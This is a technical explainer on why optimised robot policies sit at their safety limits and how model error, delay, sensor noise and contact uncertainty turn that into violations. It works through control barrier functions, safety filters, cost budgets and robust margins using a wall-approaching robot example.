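# How model error turns boundary-hugging robot policies into real safety violations

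## Safety limits, safety filters and four gaps between model and robot

A robot policy is a rule, often a neural network, that turns what a robot senses into commands for its motors. Engineers commonly produce policies by optimisation. In reinforcement learning, a training program runs the robot through many trials, usually in a simulator, and adjusts the policy to earn a higher numerical reward. Most robots must also respect limits, such as a minimum distance from people or a maximum contact force. Performance is often best right at the limit, so an optimised policy tends to operate there. A physical robot never behaves exactly like the model used to train or design its policy, so a policy that barely kept to the limit in simulation can break it in the real world. Engineers usually address this by leaving a margin between the robot's planned behaviour and the limit. They determine how much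 margin a robot needs partly from theory and partly from measurement, both of which draw on control engineering and reinforcement learning.

### A robot, a wall and a line on the floor

In a simple example, a small wheeled robot drives straight at a wall. A strip of tape runs across the floor a little way in front of the wall, and the robot's front bumper must not pass it. The distance left between bumper and tape is h, which is positive before the bumper reaches the tape, zero at the tape and negative beyond it. The policy outputs only a forward speed, and it earns more reward the sooner the robot gets close to the wall. For now, we assume an ideal robot that moves at exactly the commanded speed, changes speed instantly and measures its position perfectly.

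A robot's state x is the list of numbers that describes its situation, here just its position. The *safe set* contains every state with h(x) ≥ 0, here the floor on the robot's side of the tape. Its edge, where h(x) = 0, is the *constraint boundary*, and a *violation* is any moment when h(x) is below zero. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) defines a system as safe if it never leaves the safe set after starting in it.

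The *margin* is the measurable distance remaining between the robot and the boundary. A *back-off* is an extra distance the designer builds in by programming the controller as though the boundary were closer to the robot. If the controller treats the tape as a few inches closer than it is, the robot can overshoot a little without crossing the real tape. A robot with a generous back-off and poor brakes can still finish with no margin.

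Unlike the ideal robot, a real one needs distance to stop. A robot just short of the tape at full speed has a positive h but is already certain to cross. For this reason, *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses "constraint set" for the states that a limit permits and "safe set" for the states from which some sequence of commands can keep the robot within the limit forever. In its example, a model car on a race track can brake or accelerate by at most one metre per second squared. The faster the car is going, the further the safe set shrinks inwards from the edge of the track. The equivalent for the wall robot would be to subtract the stopping distance from h. If the robot can stop instantly, the two sets are the same and distance alone is enough.

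### The barrier condition

A controller could keep the robot safe by never letting h fall, but then the robot could never approach the wall. Ames and colleagues trace several earlier methods that came down to this demand, and point out that it is stronger than necessary. The modern version lets h fall, at a rate that depends on how much of it is left:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here dh/dt is the rate of change of h, and α is a positive constant that the designer picks. (The general theory allows any suitable increasing function of h in place of αh.) For the wall robot, h falls at the robot's speed, so the condition caps its speed towards the tape at α times the distance left. The cap is high far from the tape, where it hardly matters, and falls to zero at the tape. A robot that always drives as fast as the cap allows slows down as it nears the tape and never crosses it. A larger α lets the robot approach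 faster and brake later.

The same reasoning covers limits of any shape. On the boundary h is zero, so the condition only requires that h not decrease there, which means that the motion runs along the boundary or back inside. Mitio Nagumo showed in the 1940s that if this holds at every point of a well-behaved boundary, nothing that starts inside can get out.

A function h for which some available command always satisfies the condition is a *control barrier function*. Not every sensible-looking h qualifies. *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (Alan, Taylor and colleagues) gives the example of an inverted pendulum, a rod balanced upright by a motor at its base, with a limit on its angle and swing speed. An untilted ellipse fails the paper's slightly stricter version of the condition. When the rod is momentarily at rest at the edge of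 the ellipse, the motor's torque has no immediate effect on h, so no command can meet that condition. Adding a term that multiplies angle by speed tilts the ellipse and fixes the problem.

The guarantee is exact, but it covers only crossing the tape. A robot can satisfy the condition while almost touching the tape, as long as it is moving slowly enough. The guarantee also depends on the model, since the speed cap protects the tape only if the robot moves at the speed the controller commands, from the position the controller has on record. Ames and colleagues note that noise and modelling errors can push a real system out of the safe set. The value of h is then negative, which makes the speed cap negative, so the robot has to reverse. Reversing is useful if the tape marks a preference, but much less so if it marks a person's foot, which the robot will already have reached.

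### How a safety filter changes a command

A barrier condition can be attached to an existing policy by means of a *safety filter*, a layer between the policy and the motors. At each control step the policy outputs a command, and the filter looks for the nearest command that satisfies the condition:

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

In this formula, u is the command sent to the motors and u_policy is the policy's command. If u_policy already satisfies the condition, it is the nearest acceptable command, so the filter leaves it unchanged. For the wall robot, the filter outputs the smaller of the policy's speed and the speed cap αh.

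When a robot can move in more than one direction, the filter has to choose which part of the motion to change. *Model-Free Safety-Critical Control for Robotic Systems* (Molnar, Cosner and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a robot moving in a plane with a round obstacle, where h is the distance to the obstacle's centre minus its radius. The filter adds just enough velocity directly away from the obstacle to meet the condition and leaves the sideways motion alone, so the robot can slide around the obstacle. For many robots the calculation is a small quadratic program, a type of optimisation that a computer can solve within a control cycle.

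Wang and colleagues also describe a blunter design, the switching filter, which leaves the policy in full control until the state reaches the edge of the safe set, then hands over to a fallback controller that steers away as hard as it can. This design interferes least often, while the barrier version steps in earlier and more gently. But if the policy keeps driving the robot back to the edge, the command can chatter between the policy and the fallback controller.

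The standard safety filter changes the policy's commands as little as possible, which preserves the policy's performance but adds no spare distance. A policy that always commands more speed than the cap allows will therefore run exactly at the cap throughout its approach to the boundary. Engineers have developed versions of the barrier condition that keep some distance in reserve.

### What a cost budget limits

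Filters act while the robot runs. Much of the work on safe reinforcement learning puts the limit into training instead, using a *constrained Markov decision process*. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a robot learning by trial: at each step there is a state, an action, a reward and a chance of moving to each possible next state. The constrained version adds a second score, the cost, and a budget for it:

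maximise E[Σ γᵗ r] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c] ≤ d

E is the average over many runs, r and c are the reward and cost at each step, d is the budget, and γ is a discount factor that gives later steps less weight. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) attributes much of this formulation's popularity to convenience. Cost has the same mathematical form as reward, so a training program can subtract a weighted cost from the reward and otherwise run almost unchanged.

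Designers usually define the cost so that it is zero whenever the robot is within its limit. In *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a widely used set of simulated test tasks, a robot with a speed limit incurs a cost of one when it exceeds the limit and zero otherwise. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) defines the conventional cost as the size of the violation, so larger violations have higher costs, but the cost is still zero everywhere within the limit.

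Suppose the wall robot incurs a cost of one for every time step it spends beyond the tape. One policy always stops a metre short of the tape, a second always stops just short of it, and a third usually stops short but occasionally spends a few steps beyond it. The first two have a cost of zero, and the third is also acceptable if its average cost stays within the budget. Since reward is higher near the wall, and the budget limits only average cost and not the distance between bumper and tape, training will tend to produce the second policy rather than the first.

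A limit on average cost can be loose. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of eight simulated tasks, counts a trained policy as safe when its cost per episode, averaged over 128 test episodes, is below 25. Where a task adds one unit of cost for each step outside a permitted region, a policy could average 24 steps per episode outside it and still pass. This is a reasonable way to compare learning algorithms, which is the benchmark's purpose, but a "safe" rating does not mean that the policy stayed inside the region. Tomashevskiy (2026) also points out, in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, that a policy can meet its cost limit on average while its individual actions are unsafe in short bursts.

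One stricter formulation is a *chance constraint*, which requires the robot to stay in the safe set for a whole run with at least a stated probability. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, stress that this is not equivalent to a cost budget, although a budget on a suitable cost can imply it. Wachi and colleagues cite an inequality that shows how. The probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of steps spent in unsafe states. Without discounting, a budget of 0.01 expected unsafe steps per run therefore limits the probability of any violation to one per cent. A budget of 25 steps gives no useful limit, because a probability cannot exceed one anyway.

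Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, argue that many critical limits in robotics, such as collision avoidance, must hold at every step and should not be expressed as averages or probabilities. Of the limits used in reinforcement learning, this state-wise kind is closest to the barrier condition. It would rule out the third wall policy but accept both the first and the second. Under any of these formulations, a designer who wants the robot to keep some distance from the boundary has to specify that explicitly, for example by penalizing the robot before it reaches the tape.

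The same choice also arises with vision-language-action models, large neural networks that take camera images and a spoken or written instruction and output robot motion. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes SafeVLA, a method that trains such a model as a constrained Markov decision process with a limit on each type of cost. *VLSA* (2025) argues that such training treats safety as a soft objective and provides no explicit mechanism for enforcing a boundary while the robot runs. It instead adds a separate constraint layer to the model, which acts as a safety filter.

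### Four gaps between model and robot

A safety filter relies on a model of the robot, and a budget checked in simulation relies on the simulator. *Model error* is any difference between the modeled robot and the real one. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025) sorts the sources of model error by where in the system they arise: dynamics, perception, actuation and overall system design. For a safety limit, it helps to sort them by what they make wrong. These categories overlap. For example, a simulator that leaves out motor lag has both a sim-to-real gap and a tracking problem.

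**Sim-to-real mismatch** makes the predicted next state wrong. If the wall robot learned to brake on simulated rubber matting and the real floor is polished concrete, it will stop further on than the simulator predicted. Friction, mass and inertia are hard to measure and change with wear. A less obvious source of error is battery voltage, which affects motor torque and sags under load and with age, so a mobile robot making a hard manoeuvre may have less torque than it had in simulation. Simulators rarely model this, and Aljalbout and colleagues note that it matters most when the robot operates at its performance limit. They also warn that a policy can do well in simulation by exploiting the simulator's mistakes. They measure how well a policy transfers by the difference in reward between simulation and reality, which can miss a safety problem because a robot that stops slightly beyond the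 tape may lose no reward.

**Tracking error** occurs when the policy or filter issues a good command but the robot doesn't follow it exactly. Molnar and colleagues define it as the actual velocity minus the safe velocity that their filter calculated. In one of their simulations, the filter assumes the robot can reach any velocity instantly, but the simulated robot has inertia and needs time to respond. The robot gets past two obstacles safely with α at 0.1 or 0.2 per second, but violates the limit with α at 0.5 or 1. This is because, as their proof shows, the robot's velocity controller has to correct its errors faster than the filter lets the robot approach the boundary.

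Users often lack a figure they need for that comparison. In *Towards Data-Driven Model-Free Safety-Critical Control*, Shen, Kim and Sloth (2025) used the UR5e, a robot arm with a built-in velocity controller. Before they could set α, they had to estimate from data how quickly the controller's errors die away. On heavier machines, the mismatch can be in the brakes. Alan and colleagues used an automated truck whose actual braking differed from the commanded braking.

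**Latency and state estimation error** cause the filter to act on the wrong state. Latency is the time between an event and the robot's physical response to it. State estimation error is the difference between where the robot is and where its software places it. Either one gives the filter a wrong value of h, so the filter computes a speed for a position the robot is not in. State estimation error is typical for a drone flying close to a building, because satellite signals bounce off the walls and shift its position estimate. Latency comes from the communication links and from the motors, which take time to build up torque.

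While a robot is closing on a wall, an out-of-date reading always overstates the distance left, but a noisy reading may err either way. The noise may not average out over an approach. Aljalbout and colleagues note that many simulators add simple random noise of a fixed size, whereas errors in real sensors are often correlated from one moment to the next. A sensor that overstates the distance may therefore keep overstating it until the robot has stopped.

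**Contact uncertainty** makes the robot produce the wrong force. If the robot in the wall example has to press against the wall, say to push a button, the tape no longer sets the limit, and h becomes the permitted force minus the actual force. Real surfaces deform, stick and slip, and their friction varies with speed. To run fast, simulators replace this behaviour with contact at single points or with idealised springs and dampers. A gripper trained on such a model may squeeze a part too hard or let it slide out. Small errors also matter more here than in free space, because moving a millimetre too far against a stiff wall can produce a large force, while the same error at the tape only puts the bumper a millimetre over the line.

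These errors occur together on a working robot, and a proof can treat several of them as one. Molnar and colleagues combine imperfect tracking, time delays and modelling errors into a single disturbance with a known maximum size. Anyone who uses the proof then has to find that maximum for their robot.

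## Why optimised policies settle at the limit, and what small errors do there

The wall robot's best permitted stopping point is at the tape. Reward rises all the way to the wall, so if the robot stops short of the tape, it could always earn more by stopping slightly closer, without breaking the limit. Stopping nine centimetres short, for example, earns more than stopping ten centimetres short. Mathematicians call a limit that holds the optimum in place like this an *active constraint*.

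The general version uses a multiplier λ, which measures how much extra reward the designer would gain by relaxing the limit by one unit. At an optimum, under mild conditions,

λ × h = 0

so at least one of the two factors must be zero. If relaxing the limit would gain anything, λ is positive and h has to be zero, which puts the robot on the boundary.

The same argument applies beyond robotics. Soliman, Swartz and Baker (2008), in *A mixed-integer formulation for back-off under constrained predictive control*, note that the most profitable steady operating point of a chemical plant generally lies where several constraints meet, so engineers have to move it back inside the constraints to allow for disturbances.

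### Spending the whole cost budget

A cost budget also sets a limit, but on average cost rather than position. In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) call a safe-learning problem *tempting* if some policy that exceeds the budget earns more reward than the best policy within it. They prove that the optimal policy of a tempting problem has an expected cost equal to the budget d.

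The proof mixes two policies. In an example with a budget of 1, a cautious policy has an expected cost of 0.2 and a reward of 10. Because the problem is tempting, a more rewarding policy exists outside the budget, say with a cost of 4.2 and a reward of 15. Before each run, the robot picks one of the two at random, choosing the second with probability 0.2. Its average cost is then 0.2 × 4.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 1, exactly the budget, and its average reward is 11. This is higher than the cautious policy's reward, so the cautious policy was not optimal. The same method improves on any policy whose expected cost is below the budget.

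The result comes with conditions. It holds in expectation, so a single run may cost more or less than d. It also needs a slightly enlarged class of policies, because the robot has to remember the coin toss for the whole run and an ordinary policy looks only at the current state. Liu and colleagues argue that most environments don't need the enlargement, since the ordinary class already contains a policy that spends exactly d. (That alone does not make it the best one.)

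When the budget is zero, every acceptable policy has a cost of exactly zero, so the lemma gives no information about distance and only the active-constraint argument applies. The lemma is more worrying when the budget is positive, because the optimal policy then breaks the limit as much as the budget allows, even in a perfect simulator.

Liu and colleagues also bound how much sensor error can add. If the robot's observation is wrong by at most ε at every step, a policy that met the budget without errors satisfies

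cost ≤ d + 2LεC × [1/(1−γ) + 4γLε/(1−γ)²] × [p + γ/(1−γ)]

where

- L is how sharply the policy's action probabilities change when its observation changes, so a policy that brakes abruptly at one particular reading has a large L;
- C is the largest cost the robot can incur in one step;
- γ is the discount factor, and 1/(1−γ) is roughly the number of steps that count, which is 100 for γ = 0.99;
- p is the highest probability, over all states and actions, of entering an unsafe state at the next step.

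The extra cost disappears if ε or L is zero and grows with both. As a numerical estimate, the bound is very loose. Take γ = 0.99, C = 1 and p = 1, and suppose the sensor error shifts the policy's action probabilities by at most 0.1 percentage points (Lε = 0.001). The bound on the extra cost is then about 28, and the largest possible discounted cost is 100. If the shift is one percentage point, the bound is about 990, which is uninformative because it exceeds that maximum. Liu and colleagues interpret the p term in a one-step version of the bound as a reason to keep a safe distance from unsafe states. But p is at most 1, and in this example it is added to 99, so keeping that distance barely lowers the bound.

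*Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) has a simpler bound for simulator mismatch. The method summarises a robot's dynamics in a short list of learned numbers, and the deployed cost is at most d plus a constant times the expected error in those numbers. Both bounds start from d. A policy that used half its budget in simulation could absorb some extra cost on the real robot, but any extra cost would put a policy that used all of it over the limit.

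### A safety filter under constant pressure

A safety filter leads to the boundary by a different route. A policy that always commands more speed than the cap allows runs exactly at the cap, so the barrier condition holds with equality:

dh/dt = −αh

The distance to the tape then shrinks exponentially, so within a few seconds even the ideal robot has almost no margin. If α = 2 per second and the robot starts one metre away, it is 13.5 cm from the tape after one second, 1.8 cm after two seconds and 0.25 cm after three.

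Now let the robot drive 0.05 m/s faster than the filter commands, perhaps because of a badly calibrated wheel. The equation becomes

dh/dt = −αh − 0.05

When the bumper reaches the tape, the filter commands zero speed, but the robot is still moving forward at 5 cm per second. Beyond the tape, the filter commands the robot to reverse, and the robot stops where the commanded reverse speed cancels this 5 cm per second error, at h = −0.05/2 = −0.025 m, or 2.5 cm past the tape. It stays there as long as the policy keeps commanding it forward.

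The general bound takes two lines. Suppose the speed error varies but never exceeds δ, so that dh/dt ≥ −αh − δ. Define z = h + δ/α, the distance to an imaginary line slightly beyond the tape. Substituting gives dz/dt ≥ −αz, which is the original barrier condition for the imaginary line, so the robot never crosses that line. Therefore

h ≥ −δ/α

and a constant error of size δ produces exactly this overshoot. Control engineers call a guarantee of this type *input-to-state safety*: the disturbed robot may leave the safe set, but only by an amount that the size of the disturbance determines. Nguyen and Sreenath (2020), in *Robust Safety-Critical Control for Dynamic Robotics*, describe the same behaviour for barrier functions in general. A controller that enforces the condition on its own model can break it on the true robot, by an amount that depends on the size of the model error.

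In the formula, doubling α to 4 halves the overshoot to 1.25 cm, but a large α requires quicker motors, as the simulations by Molnar and colleagues showed. A designer who knows δ can instead include it in the barrier condition, which brings the resting point back to the tape.

### Delay and contact

The distance a robot travels during a delay is proportional to its speed. If it holds a speed of half a metre per second until a sensor detects the tape, a tenth of a second of latency puts it 5 cm over before it starts to brake.

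Delay harms a filter less than this product suggests, because the filter slows the robot throughout the approach, so an old reading overstates the distance by less and less. For an otherwise ideal robot that starts from rest, the bumper never crosses the tape if α times the delay is at most 1/e, about 0.37. With α = 2 per second, the delay can be up to 0.18 seconds. If the delay is 0.25 seconds and the robot starts one metre away, the bumper goes about 4 cm past the tape before the robot reverses. Delay up to the threshold therefore causes no crossing, at least when it is the only error, whereas even a tiny constant speed error moves the resting point.

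In contact, a position error becomes a force error:

force error = stiffness × position error

A robot that moves half a millimetre too far presses 50 newtons too hard against a surface with a stiffness of 100 newtons per millimetre, but only half a newton too hard against foam with a stiffness of one newton per millimetre. A policy that works just under a force limit on a stiff surface may therefore have only a few hundredths of a millimetre to spare, even if its margin in newtons looks comfortable.

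Some designers limit position in order to limit force, so the limit depends on the contact model. In *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning with Neighbor Action Estimation* (2026), robotic grippers hold a component by its handles. In simulation, limiting their horizontal movement to 2 cm kept the force below 30 newtons. The simulated gripper lacked a small coupler that the real one has, so the team tightened the limit to 1.5 cm and 1 cm and trained the policy for another 200,000 steps. This prevented mechanical damage to the hardware. The team knew the coupler was missing, but they would not have made this allowance for a missing part they hadn't noticed.

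### From margin to probability

A constant error produces the same overshoot every time, but many errors vary from run to run. Suppose the robot's stopping point scatters around its target in a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of one centimetre. If the target is the tape itself, half of all approaches end beyond it. Better precision would make the overshoots smaller but not less frequent.

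| Average margin, in standard deviations | Chance of violation in one approach | Chance of at least one violation in 1,000 independent approaches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | almost 100% |
| 1 | 15.9% | almost 100% |
| 2 | 2.3% | almost 100% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 74% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 3% |

The last column is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, where p is now the chance of crossing the tape in a single approach. With a margin of three standard deviations, a robot that approaches the wall a thousand times has a 74 per cent chance of crossing the tape at least once. One more centimetre of margin reduces that chance to 3 per cent.

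These figures depend heavily on the shape of the distribution. An engineer who knows only the average and the standard deviation can guarantee only that the violation rate at three standard deviations is no more than 10 per cent, about 75 times the Gaussian figure. The figures also assume that errors are independent from run to run. If a sensor has the same 3 cm offset on every approach, the thousand runs are closer to one trial repeated a thousand times, and the robot will cross the tape on nearly all or nearly none.

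### Why searching a simulator favours its mistakes

The table also assumes that the error is unrelated to how the designer chose the policy, but optimisation links the two. Training compares many policies in a simulator that overstates the stopping distance of some and understates that of others. It discards good policies that appear to cross the tape because the simulator overstates their stopping distance, and keeps policies that really stop beyond the tape but appear to stop at it because the simulator understates theirs. The surviving policy is therefore more likely than average to be one whose risk the simulator underestimates.

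*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis. If three options are all worth zero and an analyst estimates each with a random error of standard deviation one, no estimate is biased, but the highest averages 0.85. An analyst who picks it should expect to be disappointed by that much. The effect weakens when the true values differ. In a 2007 correction, Smith and Winkler put the expected disappointment at 0.54 when the values are one unit apart and 0.07 when they are three apart. Late in training, an optimiser mostly compares policies of nearly equal value, where the effect is strongest.

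Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, applied the argument to robots under the name *simulation optimisation bias*. Let J(θ) be the true average reward of a policy θ across a range of possible robots, and Ĵ(θ) the estimate from a finite set of simulators drawn from that range. Then

E[max Ĵ(θ)] ≥ max J(θ)

The truly best policy is always one of the candidates, so the highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for that policy. That policy's estimate equals its true value on average, so the highest estimate is, on average, at least as high as the best policy's true value. The gap between the two shrinks as the number of simulators grows.

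They also trained policies for two real balancing machines. Policies trained on a single simulator failed in every trial on one machine and in all but two on the other, although they had solved both tasks in simulation. Policies trained on many randomised simulators mostly succeeded. These results are consistent with the bias but don't isolate it, because a policy trained on a wrong model can fail on the real machine even if the search didn't favour the model's mistakes.

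Better evidence on limits comes from outside robotics. In *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026) had an optimiser choose settings for two simulated chemical processes and a water network, using a learned approximation of each system's true limit. With no margin, 37 to 51 per cent of the chosen settings broke the true limit. They then added a margin that covered the approximation's error at about 90 per cent of randomly drawn settings. The violation rate hardly changed, at 35 to 49 per cent.

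A second experiment, on the two chemical processes, tested whether settings near the boundary are just harder to predict. The margin was again meant to cover 90 per cent of settings, but in the worst run it covered only 17 per cent of those the optimiser chose. In almost every run, coverage was 12 to 70 percentage points higher for random settings equally close to the boundary, so most of the loss came from the optimiser's choice. When Thind and colleagues added a penalty that pulled the optimiser away from the boundary, coverage rose to 100 per cent in 28 of 30 runs. Enlarging the margin was less effective. A 99 per cent margin protected the chosen settings for one type of approximation, but made objective values about 20 to 26 per cent worse, and it still gave too little protection for a neural network.

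Robots may fare better or worse than chemical plants, but the mechanism needs only an imperfect model and a search. Improving the model does not always remove it. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which the model's average error falls to zero as data accumulate, but the overestimate for the chosen decision stays above a fixed amount.

A more reliable protection is to test the policy on data that played no part in choosing it. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) proposes a deployment test that estimates a new policy's real-world cost from recorded runs of an older, safe policy. The guarantee requires that nobody used those recordings to train or choose the new policy. The same applies to hardware trials. If an engineer tries twenty policies on the real wall robot and keeps the one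 with the fewest violations, that policy needs fresh trials before anyone can quote its violation rate.

### When small errors do no harm

Some optima lie well inside the limit. If the wall robot's job is to read a label and its camera focuses best at half a metre, reward peaks there, and a strip of tape ten centimetres from the wall doesn't affect training. Liu and colleagues would call this problem not tempting, and ordinary reinforcement learning would find the same policy. In one of Thind and colleagues' studies, the constraint was active at only 64 per cent of the optimised settings for one chemical process and 70 per cent for the other. A designer can check by training once without the limit and seeing whether the policy crosses it. If it doesn't, its distance from the boundary protects the real robot as long as that distance exceeds the combined errors.

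Training noise can also make a policy keep its distance, even if no one specifies a margin. If random slips in the simulator sometimes carry the robot over the tape, and each crossing adds cost, the policy does better by aiming short. When Liu and colleagues trained with random sensor noise, average cost fell in four of six simulated tasks. But the distance depends on the noise in the simulator. Suppose the budget permits a violation in one per cent of approaches and the simulated stopping error has a standard deviation of one centimetre. The best policy aims 2.3 cm short. If the real error is twice as large, the same policy crosses the tape in about 12 per cent of approaches. Training noise protects the robot when it is at least as large as the real error and of a similar kind, so random noise is poor preparation for a constant offset.

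Training that penalises the worst outcomes, and not just the average, can keep a policy further from the safety limit. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) reports 500 real trials of a policy trained this way on a Clearpath Jackal, a small wheeled robot. The safety rate was about 99 per cent in simulation and in the laboratory, but the share of successful runs fell from 98.3 per cent in simulation to 90.0 per cent in the laboratory. Sensor noise and actuation delays reduced task success but not safety. The laboratory had the same layout as the simulation, so the trials did not test the policy in unfamiliar surroundings.

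Some model errors barely affect the robot's behaviour. Muratore and colleagues varied the radius of a small drive gear in their simulated machines and found all their policies equally insensitive to it. Policies trained on a single simulator did, however, cope less well than the others with changes in friction or delay. The study measured reward, so a gear error could still have changed how close a machine came to a limit.

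Other errors push the robot in the safe direction. If the wall robot drives 0.05 m/s slower than commanded, the result of the earlier calculation changes sign, and the robot stops 2.5 cm short of the tape. This helps only while the error keeps the same sign. A floor may grip better than the simulated one when dry but worse when wet.

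## Barrier functions with a built-in margin

With the plain barrier condition, a wall robot that drives 5 cm per second too fast comes to rest 2.5 cm beyond the tape. The usual remedy is to make the condition stricter:

dh/dt ≥ −αh + extra term

The filter still calculates dh/dt from its model of an ideal robot, but it now enforces a stricter condition than an ideal robot would need. For the wall robot, an extra term of 0.05 m/s lowers the speed cap from αh to αh − 0.05, so the cap reaches zero before the robot reaches the tape.

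Engineers commonly left a buffer long before there was a theory for it. Kolathaya and Ames (2018) wrote in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* that no existing work let engineers estimate how large the buffer should be. Since then, researchers have worked out extra terms for several types of error. Each term requires the designer to know something different about the robot.

### When the robot does not do what the filter commands

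An *input disturbance* is an error that adds to the command, so the robot carries out u + d when the filter sends u. Kolathaya and Ames introduced the remedy, and Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions*, give it in this form:

dh/dt ≥ −αh + ‖L_g h‖²/ε

L_g h is how much one extra unit of command changes dh/dt. For the wall robot it is −1, because each extra metre per second of commanded speed makes h fall one metre per second faster. The designer picks the positive constant ε, which is unrelated to the sensor error ε in Liu and colleagues' bound. A smaller ε makes the condition stricter.

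The extra term depends on L_g h because the disturbance acts on h through the motors, as the command does. Where the motors have little effect on h, so do motor errors, and the term is small.

The filter can run without any figure for the size of the disturbance. The designer needs one only to work out how far the robot might stray. If the disturbance never exceeds δ and the robot starts inside the safe set, then

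h ≥ h* = −εδ²/(4α)

The disturbance can lower dh/dt by at most ‖L_g h‖δ, and the extra term raises it by ‖L_g h‖²/ε. In the worst case, which occurs when ‖L_g h‖ = εδ/2, the net effect is −εδ²/4. So dh/dt is always at least −αh − εδ²/4, and the floor h* follows from the imaginary-line argument used earlier for the uncorrected filter.

For the wall robot, take α = 2 per second, δ = 0.05 m/s and ε = 20. The speed cap becomes 2h − 0.05. If the robot drives 0.05 m/s too fast, its actual speed is 2h, so it slows to a stop at the tape. The formula guarantees only that the robot goes no more than 6 mm past the tape. This bound is looser because it covers every possible value of L_g h, and the wall robot's value is not the worst one.

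| ε | Speed taken off the cap | Resting point with no error | Resting point when 5 cm/s too fast | Guaranteed floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 cm/s | 5 cm short | 2.5 cm short | 0.3 cm past |
| 20 | 5 cm/s | 2.5 cm short | at the tape | 0.6 cm past |
| 40 | 2.5 cm/s | 1.3 cm short | 1.3 cm past | 1.3 cm past |
| 80 | 1.3 cm/s | 0.6 cm short | 1.9 cm past | 2.5 cm past |

The drawback, shown in the third column, is that an accurate robot stops short of the tape because the filter cannot detect its accuracy. At ε = 40 the formula is exact, and at ε = 80 its guarantee is no stronger than the plain condition's.

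The robot can go slightly past the tape under this guarantee, which is a problem if the tape marks a hard limit. The designer can instead apply the method to a smaller safe set, chosen so that the guaranteed region fits inside the real one (Alan et al.). For the wall robot with ε = 20, this means programming the tape's position as 6 mm closer to the robot than the real tape.

The plain condition is less robust than the wall robot suggests, because a speed error there has the same effect on h everywhere. Kolathaya and Ames give an example in which the effect grows with x. A system follows dx/dt = −x + x²u and must keep x at or below 2. With u = 0 it is safe, since x shrinks towards zero. But if a constant disturbance of 1 is added to u when x is 2, x grows faster and faster, becoming infinite within about 0.7 time units. Adding L_g h = −x² to the command, which corresponds to ε = 1, prevents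 this because the correction's effect on dx/dt grows with x⁴, while the disturbance's grows only with x².

The guarantee covers only disturbances that act through the motors. If a sideways gust pushes a drone in a direction its motors cannot directly counter, the designer needs a separate term. Alan and colleagues suggest combining their method with earlier robust barrier functions in such cases.

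### Concentrating the caution near the limit

With a constant ε, the filter applies the same margin at every distance. This makes little difference to the wall robot, whose speed cap at one metre falls only from 2 m/s to 1.95 m/s. This margin matters more for a vehicle that spends hours following another at a steady speed.

Alan and colleagues therefore let ε grow with h, for example as

ε(h) = ε₀ exp(kh)

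with positive constants ε₀ and k. The extra term is then strongest near the boundary and fades further inside. They call the result a *tunable* input-to-state safe barrier function. The proof goes through as long as ε never decreases as h increases, and the guaranteed floor has the same form, with ε(h) in place of ε.

Suppose the wall robot uses ε₀ = 20 and k = 20 per metre. The filter lowers the speed cap by 5 cm/s at the tape but by only 0.7 cm/s at a distance of 10 cm. In the worst case the robot still comes to rest at the tape. With no error it stops 1.8 cm short, compared with 2.5 cm for the constant version. The guaranteed floor improves slightly, to 5.6 mm.

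The benefit is clearer in a simulation by Alan and colleagues, in which a heavy truck follows a car that brakes from 15 m/s to a stop. The simulated engine, gearbox and brakes delay the truck's response, and the method treats this delay as an input disturbance. With the plain condition, the truck avoided a crash but broke its limit on following distance. Setting ε to a constant 2.5 did not prevent this violation. Lowering it to 1.5 did, but the truck then kept a larger gap even at constant speed, which would probably lead other drivers to cut in. The tunable version kept to the limit without the larger gap.

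### When the robot is not where the filter places it

State estimation error requires a different term, because the filter evaluates the whole condition at the estimated state instead of the true one. The designer has to supply a bound η on the distance between the two.

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, tighten the condition at the estimate:

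dh/dt ≥ −αh + η(A + B‖u‖)

The filter calculates h and dh/dt from the estimated state. A is the maximum change, per unit of position error, in the terms of the condition that don't include the command, and B is the maximum change in L_g h per unit of position error. Both are called *Lipschitz constants*.

For the wall robot, L_g h is −1 everywhere, so B is zero. The term αh changes by 2 m/s per metre, so A is 2. If the sensor can be wrong by up to 3 cm, the extra term is 0.06 m/s. The speed cap then becomes 2(h − 0.03), which is the same as an ordinary back-off of 3 cm.

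B matters when the direction away from an obstacle depends on the robot's position, as it does near a round pillar. A robot with a wrong position estimate may steer partly towards the pillar while its filter calculates that it is steering away. A larger command then does more harm, so the extra term grows with ‖u‖.

If a suitable command always exists, the true state never leaves the original safe set, which is a stronger result than the floor for input disturbances. But one may not exist. Dean and colleagues show that the condition can be satisfied if, at every safe state, η is smaller than at least one of these two numbers:

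‖L_g h‖/(2B) and (L_f h + αh)/(2A)

L_f h is the rate at which h changes when the command is zero. So either the motors' influence on h must be large compared with the uncertainty about that influence, or the robot must be comfortably safe without any command.

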